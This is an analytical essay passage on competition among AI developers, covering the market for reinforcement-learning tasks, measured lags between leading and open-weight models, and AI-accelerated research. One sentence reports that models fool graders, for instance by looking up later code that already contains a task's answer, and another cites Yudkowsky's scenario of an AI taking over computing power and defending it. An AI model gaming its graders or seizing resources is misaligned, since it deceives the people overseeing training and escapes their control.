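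### The market for practice tasks

Hanson imagined a market in content, and the nearest thing to it is the trade in reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks and receive automatic scores. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (January 2026), some at companies that make the environments and others at laboratories that use them.

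An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction and a grader. The instruction might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. Hundreds of tasks can use the same copy of the program.

A model learns from a task by trial and error, so it gains nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. A task that has become too easy for the leader's model can still be useful for training a weaker one, so reselling old tasks helps followers catch up more than it helps any developer pull ahead.

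The interviewees gave these prices, apart from the one for an ordinary website, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| What a developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for three months | often six or seven figures |
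| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Exclusive rights raise the total cost less than the last row suggests, because the developer also pays for compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task takes about $2,400 in compute. A thousand tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 million without exclusive rights and $4 million to $5 million with them. With compute included, the totals are $3.4 million and $6.4 million to $7.4 million, so exclusivity roughly doubles the cost. A rich developer could afford that for the tasks it cares about most. But it would own only those tasks, and a rival could commission others that taught the same skill.

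The premium also suggests that a seller who gives one laboratory exclusive rights expects to lose several other sales. This fits what is known about the suppliers' customers. Mercor, which hires specialists to train and test models, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information). Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop general models. Scale AI has supplied Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple.

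Much of what these companies sell is expert judgement. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She questions a model about situations from her own practice, as a worried parent or another doctor might, and corrects misleading or unsafe answers. Mercor's experts agree on scoring rules with others in their field before they grade a model's answers. Even if contracts keep one laboratory's files from another, an expert who has learned to write good tasks for one customer can use that skill for the next.

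Mercor is also moving from human grading to automatic practice. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Scale AI's product head, Chetan Rane, said that the share of the company's training work involving reinforcement learning rose from less than a quarter to more than half in about six months (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

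Private information can also leak through a supplier that developers share. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor through software from another company. 硅星人 reports that the breach exposed four terabytes of data. Meta stopped working with Mercor and had not resumed by July. Whatever the data contained, the breach shows the risk of several rivals giving their training projects to the same company.

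American companies also sell training data to Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine that do, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, and puts the sales at roughly half a billion dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, that figure is a Forbes estimate of what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend each year with American data-labelling firms. Nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

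Hanson was right that developers would buy content from suppliers who also serve their rivals. But the market mostly sells training material, and each buyer still has to train its own models on it, which takes skill to do well. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders often prefer to have their models imitate recorded solutions, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

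Buyers also need to know which training tasks are worth buying. Models find ways to fool graders, such as looking up a later version of the code that already contains the answer to a programming task. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. 硅星人 reports that laboratories now test whether a purchase improved their models and blacklist suppliers whose data did not help. A rival that buys the same tasks still cannot buy the results of those tests.

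### What developers keep inside

Tasks that a developer builds for itself never reach the market. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been making substantially more of their own tasks. This lets them avoid paying a supplier's profit margin and hide what they are training their models to do. It also makes sense when a developer's own staff are the experts, as they are in AI research. The tasks most useful for teaching a model to improve AI are therefore among the least likely to be for sale.

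Laboratories are also specializing. Rane told Kantrowitz that a year earlier everyone had been trying to build basic intelligence and keep up with one another, but now some were concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer uses. A developer that wanted to match all its rivals would have to build several collections of tasks at once.

Records of users' work are harder to replace. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, rejects its first attempt, corrects the second and then runs the tests. The record contains a realistic task, a typical mistake and an answer that someone accepted. Barber and Denain cite the coding company Cursor as a developer that can turn its users' data into training tasks. A popular product yields more records, which can make it better and more popular still. Hanson (2008) lists this kind of cumulative advantage among the things that widen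 a lead.

Privacy rules weaken this loop, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on their business customers' data by default. Smaller companies may also sell their records. 硅星人 reports that a founder with a profitable AI product asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend told him to sell his data instead. A record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand records of users' actions would therefore cost between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. A large laboratory can afford that, but a company with a popular assistant can collect as many records in a day.

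Licensed data is not always exclusive to one developer. Reddit, for instance, licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Its scans are private, but a rival with enough money could buy and scan the same titles. Such a collection gives its owner a head start for about as long as a rival would take to repeat the work.

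Computing power is the hardest thing to share. When Hanson listed what separates competitors, Yudkowsky added that several competitors can use the same good design, but an AI that has taken over computing power can defend that power against the others.

Developers need compute to train on the tasks they buy, and it can cost more than the tasks themselves. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Suppose two developers each buy the same 100,000 tasks for $100 million. Training on all of them takes about $240 million in compute, so a developer with only $60 million for compute can use a quarter of the tasks.

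### Content and architecture, shared and private

With compute left aside, the examples fall into four groups:

| | Shared with rivals | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Public web pages and code; open-weight models; practice tasks sold to several laboratories | Records of users' work; tasks built in-house or bought exclusively; the learned numbers of closed models |
| Architecture | The transformer; DeepSeek's published method for trial-and-error training | Unpublished designs and training methods |

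Hanson's forecast depends on content that spreads between developers, and Yudkowsky's depends on architecture that stays private. Architecture can also spread, as the transformer did, and because it helped the whole industry it supports Hanson's conclusion that no project will pull far ahead. Content can also stay private. A developer with the best records of users' work would be ahead because its rivals could not get those records, which would support Yudkowsky's conclusion. Whether an advance is public or private therefore matters at least as much as whether it is content or architecture.

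How an advance spreads depends partly on whether it is content or design. Private content can be harder to copy than a private design, because an engineer who changes employers can remember a method but not a large collection of records. But a rival can rebuild content a piece at a time and benefit a little from each piece, whereas a rival missing one crucial design insight may do a lot of work and gain nothing.

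### How delay turns into a lead

Most private advances become public eventually, so the useful question is how long rivals need to match them. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, turns that delay into a lead. Suppose the leader's ability grows by a factor *r* each year, and its rivals match everything it does after *t* years. Ability here has to be something one can multiply, such as effective compute. After *s* years the leader has reached rˢ, while its rivals have reached rˢ⁻ᵗ, where the leader was *t* years before. Dividing one by the other gives:

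lead = rᵗ

The number of years *s* has dropped out, so the lead stays the same however long the race lasts. Its size depends on growth as well as delay:

| Growth each year | Rivals copy after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |

Doubling the growth factor from 3 to 6 raises the lead only from about 1.7 to 2.4 if the delay is six months, but from 9 to 36 if the delay is two years. The model assumes steady growth, which may not last once AI systems do most of the research.

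A single large advance that nobody copies can put the leader years ahead. If the leader finds a method that makes it ten times as capable, while everything else still spreads after six months, then at threefold annual growth its lead jumps from 1.7 times to 17 times. Rivals are now about 2.6 years behind, and ordinary progress never closes the gap, because the leader makes the same progress. At sixfold annual growth, the lead is about 24 times, or 1.8 years. If rivals copy the method, the lead falls back to where it was.

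Small private gains can have a similar effect, but only if they are unequal. If every developer's secret work adds 50% a year to its ability, their relative positions don't change. If the leader's secret work adds 50% and its rivals' adds 30%, the lead grows by about 15% a year and doubles in roughly five years. A developer with more compute for experiments, or more users to learn from, could gain such an edge without a major discovery.

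In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson allowed for a few bigger advances among the many small ones. Reasoning models were one of the bigger ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an estimate that on some tests they were as large an improvement as the transformer. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, from users, yet Google and DeepSeek released their own within five months. A tenfold advance is therefore quite believable, but this example gives little reason to expect rivals to take two or three years to match it.

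## How far ahead the leading developers have been

For language models, researchers estimate the imitation lag, meaning the time rivals need to match an advance, from release dates and test scores.

### Two ways to measure a lead

In June 2026 one of the best open-weight models was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into a number from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a lead of 9 points.

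A lag of 3.4 months means that the leader was at the follower's present level 3.4 months ago. The follower can take much longer than that to reach the leader's present level if the leader has just made a big jump. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated both intervals for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. scaling01 put K3 about five months behind the best American models, but projected from past trends that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

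The forward gap is known exactly once a follower has caught up, but by then it is out of date. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, and *How far behind are open models?* discusses whether that figure describes the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did.

Epoch AI measures the gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that have taken different tests on one scale, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the website Globaia. But at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, one point represents roughly 26 days of progress.

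### Where test scores mislead

Scores usually cover only models that outsiders can test. In late May 2026, OpenAI's best released model was about three ECI points ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated its score at about 161, with a range of 158 to 166, which would probably have put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had an unreleased model, so that order is uncertain too.

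Tests also become too easy to show which of the best models is ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks, of which there were only six. AISI had to limit how much text a model could produce per task, partly so that the best models would still fail often enough to measure.

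A test near its ceiling can even reverse the ranking of models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated, because the best models already score about as high as the test's flaws allow. On ExploitBench, a harder test, GLM-5.3 came third behind the same two models.

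Developers can also choose flattering tests, or train their models for the tests everyone uses. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. By scaling01's count, none was a serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. If so, most published figures understate the gap.

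### The leading laboratories

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a model as good. Google and Anthropic took about a year to produce comparable models, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus. Leads have been shorter since then. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. OpenAI stayed first for seven months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November, and regained first place 23 days later.

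These were the best released models of four American developers on Epoch's list in late May 2026. The last column converts the difference in points at 14 points a year:

| Developer | Model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |

Each score's margin of error is larger than the differences between the scores, so the ranking could easily be wrong. A much safer conclusion is that all four companies were within a few months of one another.

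The Artificial Analysis index showed a similar picture for the top two that summer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 59.9. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a score of 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month later. Google was further back in that comparison, with 50.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But by November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a fifth version of its index and re-scored only the newest models, so its latest figures cannot be used to extend the comparison back to 2023.

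Models one point apart overall can also differ widely in particular skills. Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and Sol solved 64.6%. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, Sol scored 52.7% and Fable 5 scored 40.5%. Each company's model was well ahead on one of these tests, which fits Rane's remark that laboratories have begun to specialise.

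### Open-weight models and China

Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps can still differ, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and several American companies publish smaller open-weight models.

To measure the open-weight gap, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To judge this, Epoch recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them.

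Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace, which is closer to the six-month estimate.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points. So the gap has widened slightly on this measure, but by less than the difference between Epoch's two rules.

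The open-weight gap has been longer on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its tests.

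Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one for hacking and one for judging from photographs how far someone has got in assembling IKEA furniture:

| Test | Date of result | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
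| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again between July and October. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached the same general conclusion. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models.

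The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that open-weight models were catching up faster. It divided recent history into eras, each beginning when a leading laboratory made an important advance, and found that each generation of open-weight models took half as long as the previous one to match the first closed model of its era. This is compatible with the nearly constant lag that Epoch found, because by the time open-weight models match the first closed model of an era, the leader has usually released better ones.

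The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the index. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Chinese models are particularly good. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but would never catch up on ECI. Neither forecast is very reliable, because each extends a line through a handful of models.

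Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, concluded that the Chinese lag had not changed much. Ho thought it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls limited China's supply of chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said that the gap might be widening. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China may eventually make enough of its own.

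### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent example of one developer getting ahead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not make the model generally available because it thought the model was too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

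Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence by combining about fifteen tests into one hacking index and drawing a straight trend line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was two or three months ahead of the line.

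Being seven months ahead of the trend means that the best models would have reached this level around November if progress had continued at its earlier pace. A rival that was also moving faster than the trend could get there sooner, so the lead over rivals could be shorter than seven months.

Most of Epoch's tests measured the ability to exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Anthropic's lead in it is harder to establish. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already examined.

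AISI's first comparison, which used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that OpenAI had caught up within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two models were at a similar level. AISI then tested the later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The later version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

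ExploitBench gives a better idea of when a rival did catch up. It contains 41 real flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards points for each stage of control that a model gains over it. OpenAI published these scores:

| Released | Model | Developer | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 74.2% |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 47.9% |
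| 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 78.0% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 73.5% |

On this test OpenAI took about three months to almost match Mythos Preview, and by then Anthropic had a slightly better model. The lag was longer in other areas. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol was still 13 points behind Mythos Preview. Release dates may also understate Anthropic's lead, because its staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. But OpenAI also had its model before July and was already letting some customers try it.

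The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If that explains Mythos Preview's hacking skill, a rival that made the same improvements would gain the same skill without copying anything. But no one can tell from test scores whether Anthropic's jump came from a better design, better data or more compute.

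Followers can also do a great deal without matching the leader. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had worked out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users were exposed to this attack even though GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models.

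### Why some developers do better than others

Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tries to explain how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. A poorer company can make up for having less compute by finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' answers.

Ho doubts that poorer companies will find better methods faster than richer ones. A shortage of chips pushes them to be efficient, as DeepSeek has been, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much. The leaders can also copy from everyone else, since they read their papers. Copying takes time, though. Academics took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a company that understood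 a rival's new method on the day of release might need another three months to train a model with it.

Ho thinks distillation helps most, and guesses that it makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. If that is right, followers can stay a few months behind the leaders for a long time but are unlikely to overtake them.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this formula:

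ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

Here y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and a is a constant. The left side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The "period" term measures progress that all developers shared, and the "company" term measures how much better a company's models do than their compute and date would predict. The "model" term is whatever the other terms don't explain. If a model scores 50%, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to its log-odds, which raises its score to about 69%.

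Dividing a company's term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a compute multiplier. Microsoft's term was 1.41, so it got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would get from 60 times as much. DeepSeek's term was 0.28, which gives a multiplier of 2.3.

Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the differences in performance, company advantages for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Even within one company, some models used their compute about 40 times as efficiently as others, so a company's advantage probably isn't a single secret method that it applies every time.

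Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end, and did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The figures are changes in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
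| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, which rose about 5,000-fold. Among small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and the gains came about equally from shared progress and from individual companies' advantages. Part of the company advantage is distillation, however, since Nvidia made Minitron from a larger model and the compute figure leaves out that model's training.

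The frontier result is less certain than it looks because the compute figures for closed models are outside guesses. The guess for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, some sixty times Epoch's own rough estimate for GPT-5, a later and better model. If the guess is far too high, the formula overstates the effect of compute and offsets the excess with a large negative number in the row for the model itself, where the −1.3 appears. Compute was still the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the guessed figures, but leaving them out also removed the largest closed models.

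The study also excluded reasoning models, because it had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When ten of them were added, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute. Reasoning models have produced much of the progress since early 2025, so the study describes the period up to then better than it describes 2026. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent Claude models is another reason not to extend the study's result to later years.

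The study's most important limitation for the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is that its formula gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period. Suppose a company made a major discovery in 2024 and its rivals copied it six months later. The company's next model would be unusually good for its compute, but the formula would put most of the gain in the "model" term. So although the study is good evidence that companies differ in efficiency, it doesn't reliably show how large a temporary lead from one insight can be.

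### Short leads and undiscovered insights

Hanson's view predicts leads of a few months, but so does Yudkowsky's, as long as nobody has found a decisive insight. Until then, developers would compete with ordinary improvements and stay close together.

For a rough calculation, suppose decisive insights arrive at random, at a steady average rate. About 3.7 years passed between GPT-4's release and December 2026. If such insights came once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 2%. If they came once every two years, it would be 16%, and if once a decade, 69%. So short leads since 2023 are strong evidence against frequent decisive insights but very weak evidence against rare ones, and Yudkowsky said one or two might be enough.

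The large advances that did arrive give Hanson's view more support. Reasoning models and Mythos Preview were both much larger improvements than usual, and in each case at least one rival was close behind within about five months. But these are only two cases, and both involved companies that announced what they had achieved. A rival that knows something is possible will work harder to repeat it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement, and a project that wanted to keep a lead could stay silent for much longer.

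## Whether a lead grows once AI does the research

Leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another while people did most of their research. Yudkowsky expected the leader to pull far ahead once an AI system could do the research itself, because each improvement would help the system find the next. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It can happen across a whole industry, but it would be a local takeoff only if it happened inside one project.

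### UberTool, Engelbart and a project's own share of progress

Hanson tested this idea without AI by imagining UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another. For instance, a lathe can cut parts for a better drill, and the drill can help someone build a better lathe. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that such loops contribute to growth but usually run out quickly. He thought no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Engelbart's team seemed to have an ideal loop, yet its tools did not make it hugely productive even at improving those tools.

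Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools barely helped with the hard part of the work. A writer's brain still had to produce the sentences, and no software could speed that up. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%.

Yudkowsky used the letter *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, for how much further improvement each improvement produces. If *k* is 0.2, a 50% gain leads to another 10%, then 2%, and the total levels off at about 62%. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains never fade. He thought an AI might reach a *k* of 1 or more because, unlike Engelbart, it could improve the thing that does the thinking.

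He also pointed out that a project gets most of its progress from outside. If a project makes only 1% of the progress it uses, then speeding up its own work by 50% speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. A project that makes 30% would gain 15%. The same arithmetic gives much larger gains if AI makes the project's own work ten times as fast:

| Share of its progress that the project makes itself | Total speed if its own work is 50% faster | Total speed if its own work is 10 times as fast |
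|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 times | 1.09 times |
| 30% | 1.15 times | 3.7 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |

In the middle row, the project would end up making 3 of every 3.7 units of progress itself, or 81%, if everyone else carried on as before. So a large enough boost can leave a project with little need for the other projects it once depended on. No leading AI developer has published what share of its progress it makes itself, but the share must be far above 1%, since each keeps many of its methods secret.

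Hanson thought people who expect a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead of the rest, underrate how much everyone depends on everyone else. He quoted his own 1999 essay, where he observed that futurists like to imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build them. He wrote that a local takeoff likewise requires a field that can progress without relying on advances in other fields.

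Yudkowsky accepted that no company or country had used computers to take over the world by 2008, and that even a much more successful Engelbart would have had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. AI developers still buy chips and electricity. If half of a developer's progress came from growth in compute and only the other half became ten times as fast, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast.

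### How faster research changes a lead

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a scenario he did not expect to happen, in which countries race to run emulated human brains on very fast computers. If the emulations think ten thousand times as fast as people, fifty minutes gives them almost a year of thinking time. If one country found a way to make them 50 percent faster fifty minutes before its rivals did, it might find several further improvements before the rivals found the first. The example showed that the value of a lead depends on how much the leader can do with the time.

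The constant-lag model, in which the lead equals yearly growth raised to the power of the imitation lag in years, gives the same result for AI developers. Suppose ability grows threefold a year and rivals are half a year behind, so the leader is about 1.7 times as capable. If research becomes ten times as fast, each year brings ten years' worth of the old progress, and yearly growth rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. What happens to the lead depends on the lag:

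| Speed of research | Imitation lag | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 6 months | 243 times |
| Ten times as fast | 3.3 months | 21 times |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 1.7 times |

The dispute is therefore about whether copying speeds up as much as research does. In the last row it does, and the leader gains nothing on its rivals. In the fourth row, half of the original lag shrinks tenfold and the other half stays the same. That could happen if AI can work out a rival's method in days, but training a model with it still takes three months. Slow training would also hold back the leader, unless the leader could improve its existing models without long new training runs.

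The lead can also grow if rivals stay a fixed time behind the leader. Suppose an ordinary year of progress triples capability, and four successive years bring one, two, four and eight ordinary years' worth of progress. The leader will be 1.7 times as capable as a rival six months behind in the first year, then 3 times, 9 times and 81 times. The gap grows even though the rival's own research is accelerating too, because the rival reaches each speed six months later.

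Rivals could keep pace by copying if their AI researchers are as good as the leader's. They will be if the leader sells its best model, but probably not if it keeps the model to itself. Stealing the finished model is the fastest way to catch up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights too (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

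### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

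METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training compute faster. If about half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better methods and data, progress from those sources must have become almost three times as fast to produce the overall figure.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains part of the reasoning: a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. That argument is weaker against a breakthrough whose benefit grows with compute. The transformer's advantage kept growing for years while compute grew at its usual pace, and a newer method's advantage could do the same without AI doing any of the research.

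Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team partly disagreed about the findings. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was missing too much.

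Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could copy what it has learned about automating research, and that redacting the details will delay them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing them risked providing "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Anthropic was also keeping its best AI research assistants to itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, were behind the recent gains.

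When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. If that meant the rest of the industry was accelerating less than Anthropic, and the difference lasted, Anthropic's lead would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, again assuming that ordinary growth is threefold. But METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

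At least one rival is automating its research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research.

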